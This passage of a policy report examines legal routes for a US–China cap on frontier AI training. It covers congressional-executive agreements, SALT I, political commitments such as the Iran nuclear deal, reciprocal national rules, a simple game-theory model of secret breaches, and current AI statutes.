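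The opposing argument is that a cap on the most capable AI models could limit American armaments even if private companies own the models, because the armed forces buy much of what they use from private companies. An agreement that stopped Lockheed Martin from building missiles would clearly limit American armaments, even though the missiles still belonged to the company. A cap on AI models could also deprive the military of systems it planned to use. The comparison is weakened by the fact that most customers for frontier models are civilians, but it would be stronger if the cap covered models that companies were training for the Pentagon.

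A cap on the Defense Department's own training runs would be much more likely to fall under the provision, as would an agreement that treated AI as a weapon. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt frontier development, note that some versions might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the security threats they could pose. A president who sought public support for a deal by comparing AI to nuclear weapons would also supply an argument that the deal was arms control.

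Exempting military AI would ease the legal problem but could ruin the agreement. China would want the same exemption, and either government could then move a prohibited training run into a military facility. A cap strict enough to be worth having would probably limit both countries' armed forces, so asking Congress to approve the agreement would be safer.

The president's lawyers could still argue that an agreement based purely on the president's constitutional powers falls outside the rule, which applies only to action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". But the Justice Department itself wrote in 1972 that the provision was meant to stop presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own. An AI company that lost a training run would also have a financial reason to challenge the agreement in court.

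### SALT I: a five-year freeze by joint resolution

The closest precedent for an AI cap made with Congress but without a treaty is the Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the SALT I arms control package. The United States and the Soviet Union began the talks in November 1969. By 1972 they had agreed on a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, the ABM Treaty, but not on a full treaty limiting the missiles themselves. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the Interim Agreement a "holding action" to limit competition while negotiations continued.

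President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both texts in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither country could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1. The United States had 1,054 of these and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including some under construction. The agreement also capped missile launchers on submarines, though a country could add some if it dismantled older ones. Each side would check the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission would deal with questions about compliance.

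The 1961 act required either a treaty or legislation. The State Department recommended a joint resolution of both houses for the Interim Agreement, a stopgap until the two countries could negotiate a permanent treaty. The ABM Treaty went to the Senate in the usual way. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2, so a shortage of Senate votes was not the reason for using a joint resolution for the Interim Agreement.

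Nixon did not want either side to start new projects while Congress deliberated, so the two governments reached an understanding, the "standstill", that neither would do anything the agreements prohibited unless one of them gave notice that it would not proceed. In *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), Nixon's lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel admitted that a "technical argument" could be made that this broke the 1961 act, but concluded that it was lawful. They reasoned that Nixon was asking Congress for approval and that the standstill merely preserved the situation until Congress answered.

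The opinion would be useful to a president who wanted an AI pause to begin at once. The United States and China could sign a six-month cap, keep to it while Congress considered a joint resolution, and drop it if Congress refused. But the standstill mostly restrained projects that the US government was paying for. The defence secretary had already suspended work on a missile defence site in Montana, and the lawyers noted that the government could cancel its contracts and compensate the contractors. By contrast, companies pay for most frontier training runs with their own money. The opinion also relied on a broad presidential power to withhold funds, a power that Congress restricted two years later. No court ever ruled on the standstill.

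In August the House approved the Interim Agreement by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington who thought the agreement favoured the Soviet Union, slowed it in the Senate. Nixon's officials replied that the United States was ahead in bombers, multiple-warhead missiles and technology generally. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson answered, in a report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). Congress accepted Jackson's amendment urging the president not to agree to inferior numbers in a future treaty. Nixon signed the joint resolution (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 92-448*, 1972) on September 30, and the agreement took effect on October 3.

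Approval took just over four months, but the negotiations before it took two and a half years. An executive agreement saves time only after the parties have a text. SALT I was also easier to verify than an AI cap would be, because satellites could count missile silos. Even so, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank critical of the accord, lists new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches. Moscow said they were for launch control. American officials raised the matter in the joint commission in 1973 and did not close it until 1977, so a similar dispute would outlast an AI pause of a few months.

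Jackson was right about technology. The freeze limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile. A cap on the computation used in training would have the same weakness if developers could keep improving their algorithms. China might also repeat his complaint about unequal numbers, since freezing AI at existing levels would preserve an American lead, and Chinese leaders would have to explain why they had accepted it.

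The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 without a replacement. Shortly before, the two governments had said they would do nothing inconsistent with it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the State Department and the Senate committee's counsel both regarded these statements as non-binding. A binding extension would probably have had to go back to Congress.

The restraint outlasted the Interim Agreement, which expired in 1977. President Jimmy Carter signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Carter and later Ronald Reagan kept to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan accused the Soviets of violations in 1984 and 1985 but still thought mutual restraint served American interests. He abandoned the limits in 1986. Both sides had kept to most of them because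 exceeding them would have invited the other to do the same. With AI, a government might hope to gain a decisive lead before its rival could respond.

Later presidents seldom copied Nixon's method. A State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. *Strategic Arms Limitation White House Statement* (Carter, 1979) promised to submit SALT II that way. Senators have often defended this practice. A resolution proposed in 1976, which the Justice Department (1976) reviewed for the White House, would have declared that any agreement containing a significant military or economic commitment was a treaty. A president could lawfully take an AI cap to both houses instead, but could expect some senators to resent the choice.

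Nixon's trip to Moscow also produced the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which needed no vote in Congress. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, lists it among the documents signed there. The agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on the other side's ships. It took effect on signature, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The president could make it alone because it governed how the armed forces behaved without reducing them. Rules on how military AI systems should behave near the other side's forces might work the same way.

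### How China approves an agreement

Chinese law also provides several ways to approve an international agreement. Under a 1990 statute on concluding treaties, the Foreign Ministry, or another ministry working with it, submits a draft to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify political treaties, such as those on peace or friendship, and agreements on borders or extradition. It must also ratify any agreement whose terms differ from existing Chinese law. Many other agreements need only the State Council's approval, and ministries can conclude some in their own names.

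China could treat a cap on AI training as a political treaty, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would have to ratify, or as an ordinary intergovernmental agreement. The choice would affect the timetable less than it does in the United States. Ratification might add only weeks, because the Standing Committee normally meets about every two months and does not in practice reject what the Communist Party's leadership has decided.

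The United States and China have made executive agreements before. Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed one on scientific cooperation in 1979, and the two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024. In 1998 the US Defense Department and China's defence ministry agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. These agreements required much less of either country than a halt to its leading AI projects would.

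### What happens when the president changes

An executive agreement binds the United States, so it remains in force when a new president takes office. For example, the United States concluded the agreement with Iran on January 19, 1981, the day before Reagan replaced Carter. Reagan's administration carried it out and defended it before the Supreme Court that summer in Dames & Moore.

A new president can also leave an executive agreement. The ALI Adviser notes that presidents often assert the authority to end these agreements for the United States, usually by giving whatever notice the agreement requires. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016. Donald Trump took the country out in 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. A treaty would not have prevented this kind of reversal, since presidents have also withdrawn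 from Senate-approved treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty in 2002.

A new president could also undermine an AI agreement without leaving it. If the cap on American companies rested on an executive order, the president could revoke it on the first day. The United States might then be breaking its promise to China, but the companies could resume training. If Congress had put the cap in a statute, the cap would remain law until Congress repealed it, although a hostile administration could enforce it weakly. Some scholars therefore think that an agreement approved by Congress can be harder for a president to abandon than a treaty.

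*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) tested whether treaties or congressional-executive agreements last longer. It tracked US agreements from 1982 to 2012 through *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list, and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list. Treaties lasted longer, which challenges the common view among lawyers that the two forms are interchangeable.

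The result does not prove that the Senate's approval makes an agreement last. Presidents may choose the treaty form for commitments that they already expect to keep, and they can show a foreign partner that they are serious by working to win 67 votes. If so, making a weak AI deal a treaty would not make it last longer. Nyarko also measured how long agreements stayed in force, not whether governments complied, so an agreement that one side ignored for years could still count as lasting.

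The finding also has little bearing on an agreement meant to be short. A six-month AI cap signed in early 2027 would expire well before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, while a five-year agreement like SALT I would have to survive at least one new president.

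## Political commitments between leaders

An executive agreement is quicker to make than a treaty, but the president's lawyers must still find legal authority for it, and the State Department must explain that authority to Congress. A political commitment avoids most of this work. Two presidents can agree to one in a meeting and announce it the same day. The understandings on AI that the United States and China have reached since 2024 have all been political commitments.

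### How governments make a promise that is not law

American presidents make non-binding commitments under their general power to conduct diplomacy. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has addressed how far that power goes. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), found that the executive branch in practice claims it can make non-binding agreements on almost any topic without asking Congress. These agreements also involve less paperwork. A federal agency needs the State Department's approval before negotiating a binding agreement and again before concluding it. For a non-binding agreement, a Federal Trade Commission official told the researchers, the agency emails the State Department, which either approves the text or asks for a change such as "intend to" in place of "shall".

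Some political commitments are joint statements that leaders issue after a meeting and read much like press releases. Others look like treaties, with numbered articles, a start date and a procedure for disputes. An AI commitment could therefore set an exact cap on training runs without creating a legal duty.

Governments mainly use verbs to show that they do not intend a text to bind them. The US State Department advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a non-binding text and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. The final draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement said that developed countries "shall" lead in cutting emissions. The Obama administration could not have accepted a binding target without Congress, and the conference changed the word to "should" just before adopting the text.

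"Will" is a less clear signal of whether a text is binding. British officials use it instead of "shall" to show that a text is not binding, but Bradley and colleagues list it among the words the State Department recommends against. American leaders use it anyway, in 84% of the more than 800 joint statements that Bradley and colleagues collected, and even "shall" appears in 12%.

Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement is legally binding, because its wording is an unreliable guide. In the 1990s the United States regarded certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain as binding, while the other three did not. If the United States and China announced that both "will" limit training runs for six months, one might later accuse the other of breaking international law, and the accused government might deny that the announcement was legally binding.

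### Why governments often keep such promises anyway

A government has no legal claim if its partner breaks a political commitment. But courts or police enforce few treaties either, and governments keep both kinds of promise for similar reasons. They may benefit from the arrangement, or expect the other side to retaliate if they break it. In 2020 the United States made a non-binding agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan. President Biden, who inherited the agreement, said the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops if the troops had stayed past the final deadline.

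Retaliation works best when both sides have to keep cooperating. The United States and Canada have a non-binding arrangement to cooperate against tobacco and alcohol smuggling, and either can stop if the other does. Sharing reports of AI accidents would work the same way. Retaliation would work less well for a halt in training. Either country could restart if the other did, but a country that cheated for four months would keep the model it had trained, and the other could not recover the lost time by resuming its own training.

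The closest US–Chinese precedent is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The White House announced it in a fact sheet and China in its own account of the visit, but neither published an agreed text. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. It may have reduced hacking for a while, but nobody could tell by how much without an agreed text or inspections.

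### When the non-binding form is the better choice

Treaties and executive agreements have both become less common. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama's sent about five, while executive agreements fell from 257 a year to 148. Non-binding agreements are harder to count because no law required the government to collect them until 2023. Bradley and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 from the previous three decades, partly by suing three departments for records. They conclude that the use of non-binding agreements has accelerated, and that most of the important agreements of the three administrations before 2023 were non-binding. Agencies are less likely to have digitised their older agreements, so a count over time could exaggerate the growth.

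Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* gives reasons to prefer non-binding agreements besides avoiding Congress. They suit fast-moving technology and politically sensitive subjects, and they let governments act quickly. They can also start a deeper relationship, in which each side takes risks it would not take in a binding text. A Justice Department antitrust official made the same point to Bradley and colleagues, calling non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" and saying that the department tends to use them with countries including China.

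Hathaway thinks a binding agreement is better when a country has to make a large commitment up front and wants more assurance that its partner will perform. By that test, talks about testing AI models can stay informal, but an informal commitment is poorly suited to a long halt that makes American companies lose their lead. China might want more assurance too. When George W. Bush proposed a non-binding arms reduction deal to Vladimir Putin, Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to make sure the United States was committed.

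Hathaway also says that informality becomes a way around the rules when officials use it to escape democratic scrutiny or checks within their own government, or when they leave the foreign partner unsure whether the text is binding. Her main remedy is transparency. The reporting law that Congress tightened in 2022 also covers non-binding agreements if they could significantly affect foreign policy or if the leaders of Congress's foreign affairs committees request them in writing. But the law exempts agreements that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make or carry out under their own authorities. These bodies are the most likely to handle a promise about military AI or the monitoring of Chinese data centres.

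### The Iran nuclear deal: exact limits without legal force

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how detailed a political commitment can be. Iran concluded it that July with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for weapons, and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years, it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old design.

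Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran's declared sites. If Iran refused them entry to a suspicious site elsewhere, the process for resolving the dispute could take no more than 24 days. Five votes on a commission of the eight parties were enough to require Iran to let them in, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. On this point the deal was stricter than MIRI's draft AI treaty, which appears to give the United States and China vetoes.

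Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal, and its text describes the steps as "voluntary measures". The State Department called it a political commitment, while Iran insisted it was binding. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a House committee that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Majorities in both houses voted against the deal but could not stop it. Obama carried out the American commitments by using powers Congress had already given the president to waive sanctions. A president could use the same method for an AI commitment only if a suitable statute already existed.

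Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, because the nuclear deal gave it no legal claim. The court ordered the United States to exempt some humanitarian goods and aircraft parts from the sanctions, and the United States responded by ending that treaty. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

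The deal's main penalty was snapback, the automatic return of suspended sanctions, and this part was legally binding. In July 2015 the UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, which also set out how they could return. If any party to the deal notified the Council of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but here a veto could only block the vote to keep them lifted.

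The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, gave notice on August 28, 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed on September 19, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four a week later. The sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before the procedure was due to expire, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

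The exact limits in the Iran nuclear deal made it easy to tell who was complying. Inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying in 2018 and could tell when it stopped in 2019. But exact limits could not prevent the United States from openly withdrawing under Trump. Making the deal legally binding might not have prevented this either, since Trump also left the Paris Agreement, which is binding in most respects.

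Snapback would be harder to copy. A 30-day procedure would use up a sixth of a six-month pause. Snapback also requires a suspended penalty that can be restored, and the Security Council has no sanctions on the United States or China. The two countries would have to reimpose national measures instead, such as chip export controls that Washington had agreed to suspend.

### What the United States and China have promised on AI

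American and Chinese promises on AI have become broader since 2024, but the two governments' accounts of them have moved further apart.

| Promise | US record | Chinese record | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | White House statement | Official statement with the same point | Nothing |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Official statement in nearly the same words | Whether the next round took place on time |
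| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Same fact sheet | Same statement | Whether the governments opened it |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks to reporters | General pledge of cooperation on AI | Nothing without a text |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Treasury secretary's television interview | Xi's general call for human control of AI | Nothing |

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks achieved little because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

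That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The promise was clear, but it changed little for the United States, whose policy already required a human in the loop. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so neither could verify that the other was keeping the promise.

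AI was on the agenda again when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with the two presidents' agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". At the summit, the two countries also set up joint boards on trade and investment. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on September 24 that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism, during a round of economic talks in the United States.

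Xi was in Washington for a state visit that week, and the two governments then published their most specific promises on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using the Trump administration's name for all AI. China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel but kept the term "AI". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

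The two sides also differed slightly on when the next exchange would take place, with the Americans saying "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If a conversation between the leaders counts as a round of the dialogue, the promise is very easy to keep.

The incident channel would be more useful if both sides knew when to use it. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington could decide that the incident was too minor to report and still keep its promise. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott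 Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Singer had proposed such an exchange in May, with limits on what each side revealed.

None of this committed either country to slow down. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead. An agreement with serious verification would require the kind of openness he was rejecting.

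Trump's tone changed after he met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19. He told reporters the next day that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xi's words are compatible with joint guardrails, but they do not show that he had agreed to any particular one.

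Bessent went further in a CNBC interview on the same day as Trump's remarks. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US broadcaster VOA noted that neither government had included this in any written statement after the talks.

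The military understanding covers far more than the nuclear promise of 2024 but is much vaguer. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved" in the decision, and each country can decide which actions are "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

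Even a short joint text would show whether Beijing accepts Bessent's account. The two governments had already agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, and they could put the promise about AI in a similar document.

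## Reciprocal national rules: matching laws in place of a shared text

Two governments that cannot agree on a joint text can still adopt matching rules. Each country restricts its own AI companies and keeps the restriction only as long as the other does the same. These rules bind the companies but not the governments, so either country can end its restriction at any time. A national rule would also probably fall outside the 1961 restriction on agreements that limit US armaments.

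### How one rule invites another

Suppose the United States moves first. The Commerce Department, using powers that Congress has given it, bars American companies from starting training runs above a certain size. It tells Beijing the size, the starting date and what it would accept as a matching rule, and it writes into the American rule the condition that China match it. China then has perhaps 60 days to do so. Once both rules are in force, each government watches the other's companies and suspends its own rule if it finds a breach.

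The country that acts first takes a risk, because its companies pause for those 60 days while their rivals keep working. The country in the lead can take this risk more easily, because American companies would lose part of their lead, whereas Chinese companies would fall further behind.

American law has allowed this kind of condition for a long time. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee and hides into the country free of duty, but told the president to end this for any country that charged unreasonable duties on American goods. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Field v. Clark* (1892). An AI rule could work similarly if Congress had authorised the cap itself. An illustrative version might read:

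> (1) No person may carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States, and no American company may do so abroad.
>
> (2) Paragraph 1 takes effect on March 1, 2027. It lapses on April 30 unless the Secretary of Commerce certifies that China has a rule in force with substantially the same effect.
>
> (3) Every 30 days after that, the Secretary must publish a finding on whether China is enforcing its rule.
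>
> (4) If the Secretary finds a serious breach, the Secretary must notify China. If China does not end the breach within 14 days, the Secretary must suspend paragraph 1.
>
> (5) The Secretary must restore paragraph 1 within seven days of finding that China has returned to compliance.

Paragraph 1 covers American companies abroad so that they cannot move a large training run to a data centre in another country. Paragraph 2 contains the invitation and its deadline. The words "substantially the same effect" let China use its own legal form, but they also leave the Secretary a lot of discretion. Companies that wanted to resume training would lobby over how it was used.

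Paragraph 3 requires regular findings so that officials cannot put off an awkward decision. Paragraph 4 uses "must" so that China can expect a response. The 14 days protect the arrangement from a false alarm or a run that the Chinese government did not know about, although they also give a deliberate cheat two more weeks. Without paragraph 5, one dispute could end the arrangement permanently.

### Three precedents

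The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 rested on conditional announcements. On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing but would feel free to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both countries went ahead with tests planned for that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. By then, President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from October 31, when test-ban talks would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he did not resume testing, and none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

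At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to give notice first. France had made no promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It did so on September 1, two weeks before the United States, and set off dozens of bombs that autumn, including the largest ever exploded. A series that size takes months to prepare, and the moratorium had not restricted preparation. An AI cap limited to training runs would leave the same gap, because a country could stockpile chips and design its next model while it waited.

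The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92 went further and moved quickly. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's many short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. On September 27 he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships, and he called on Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992, and the United States finished its withdrawals by July.

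The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty, but also without inspections. In 2004 a State Department official said that Russia had not kept all its promises, and outsiders still have to estimate how many of these warheads it has. Bush did not make the main American withdrawals depend on a Soviet reply, because his government thought they were worthwhile anyway. Some AI measures are also worth taking alone. A government might order better protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) whatever its rival did, but it would be much less willing to halt its leading companies unless its rival did the same.

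The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is closer to ordinary regulation. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The lists are not legally binding. Each member writes them into its own export controls and decides for itself whether to license a particular sale.

The weakness is that members do this at different speeds. In December 2013 they added software for breaking into computers to the control list. The European Union updated its controls about a year later. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws. The United States persuaded the other members to narrow the entry in 2017 and issued its own rule only in October 2021.

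Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide on export controls by consensus, which has been difficult since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the United States and some allies have adopted matching controls on their own. In September 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The waiver makes reciprocity part of US law, although it only rewards allies that match the controls and does nothing to restrain rivals.

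### How long a breach can stay hidden

Moscow ended the test moratorium openly. With AI, a secret breach is the bigger worry, and a simple game-theory model suggests roughly how quickly the other side would have to respond.

Suppose two countries each choose every month whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R. If both race, each gets a lower payoff, P. A country that races in secret while the other holds back gets the highest payoff, T. The other country responds after k months, and both race from then on. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a country values next month's payoff compared with this month's.

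Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for k months and P afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Holding back therefore pays if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With d at 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the longest tolerable delay is six months. With d at 0.8, the limit is three months. A government that cares mostly about the next few months, perhaps because of an election, will hold back only if it expects a much faster response.

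The delay runs from the start of the breach until the other country is racing again. It includes the time it takes to notice the breach, the 14 days' notice in the sample clause, and the time idle companies need to restart. The payoffs are invented, so six months is not a forecast, but the effect of changing them is informative.

| Change to the example with d = 0.9 | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
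| No change | Six months |
| One country expects to do well in an open race, so its P is 2 | Three months for that country |
| Each month there is a 10% chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason | Three months |
| A breach has a 25% chance of winning a permanent lead worth 5 a month | Three months |
| A breach has a 50% chance of winning such a lead | None |

In the last case, a country that has cheated can expect an average of 3 a month even after the other responds, the same as it would get by holding back, so the extra payoff before the response is a net gain. If a breach were certain to win outright, cheating would be the better choice at any discount factor unless the response was immediate. Some people expect recursive self-improvement to create this situation, since a few months' head start might grow by itself.

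A known end date also defeats the condition. Suppose both rules expire after six months and a response takes two. A country that starts cheating in month five will face no response before the rules expire, so both countries can expect a race from then on. Cheating in month three therefore brings no extra penalty, because the response would arrive in month five, when the race would start anyway. By the same reasoning, neither country has a reason to comply in month one. Real governments may not be this calculating, and a breach could damage their other dealings with each other. Even so, rules that continue until a review finds a reason to end them are safer than rules with a fixed end date.

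### Making restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper from the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is about the possibility that one side wins outright. "Restraint" here means that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it could. It does not mean slowing AI down. Patell and Guest worry that a rival who doubted this restraint might attack before the United States pulled too far ahead.

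Patell and Guest point out that a country with a decisive advantage might no longer worry about retaliation. The penalties for breaking a promise made today may also look small once the country is far stronger, and its leaders by then may want different things from the leaders who made the promise.

Spending money to prove good intentions does not help much. In the model, an aggressive government would pay as much as a peaceful one, because it too wants to avoid an attack while it builds up its advantage. Penalizing a government only if it breaks its word is more promising, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from dominating the other country. Damage to a government's reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited.

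One of the paper's more speculative ideas is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The size of the deposit is hard to set, because an amount that looks huge now might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. That country might also be able to take the chips back by force.

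Escrow could also support a cap on training. In the example above, if the cheating side forfeited assets worth 10, twice the monthly payoff from cheating, when the other side responded, the longest tolerable delay would rise from six months to eight. That would help against ordinary cheating but do little about a breach that let the cheating side win outright.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures now, and they are not sure it should. They are more hopeful about combining several modest steps, such as regular diplomacy, training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. These might be enough if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary. The same uncertainty could weaken a reciprocal cap, because a government that thinks a decisive lead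 might be possible has a reason to cheat.

Export controls on chips are a more familiar penalty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped by then. Washington could make such sales depend on China keeping its cap. But members of both parties wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A president who could not lift that ban could not use access to those chips as a reward or a penalty.

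### Which rules could countries match today?

The European Union and China both have rules in force on general-purpose or generative AI. The United States has several bills but no federal statute on frontier models. California and New York have their own laws.

| Rule | Threshold | What companies must do | Main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, and document models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
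| China's Interim Measures | No computing threshold | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Warnings, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further tiers by revenue and spending | Publish safety plans, report incidents and, if large, undergo audits | Up to $1 million per violation per day | In a House committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Submit models for government testing before release | Daily fines | Not enacted |

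None of the existing rules caps training. If the United States copied the European rule, companies in both places would have to document and manage the risks of their models, but they could keep building them as fast as before. Matching the existing rules would therefore lead companies to disclose more about frontier AI without limiting how fast they develop it.

The American threshold is ten times the European one. Scher and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 would probably have been above the European threshold and below the American one, and DeepSeek-R1 below both. If the US and China both adopted a threshold of 10²⁶, their laws could therefore restrict American companies but miss a Chinese company that trained its models with less compute.

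Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. The European Commission can update its threshold without new legislation (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025), but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials only raise the threshold, not lower it. Congress would have to act if training runs below it became dangerous. Any change to the threshold in the Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also need a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing (Anadolu, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). As computing gets cheaper, ever larger runs would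 escape it.

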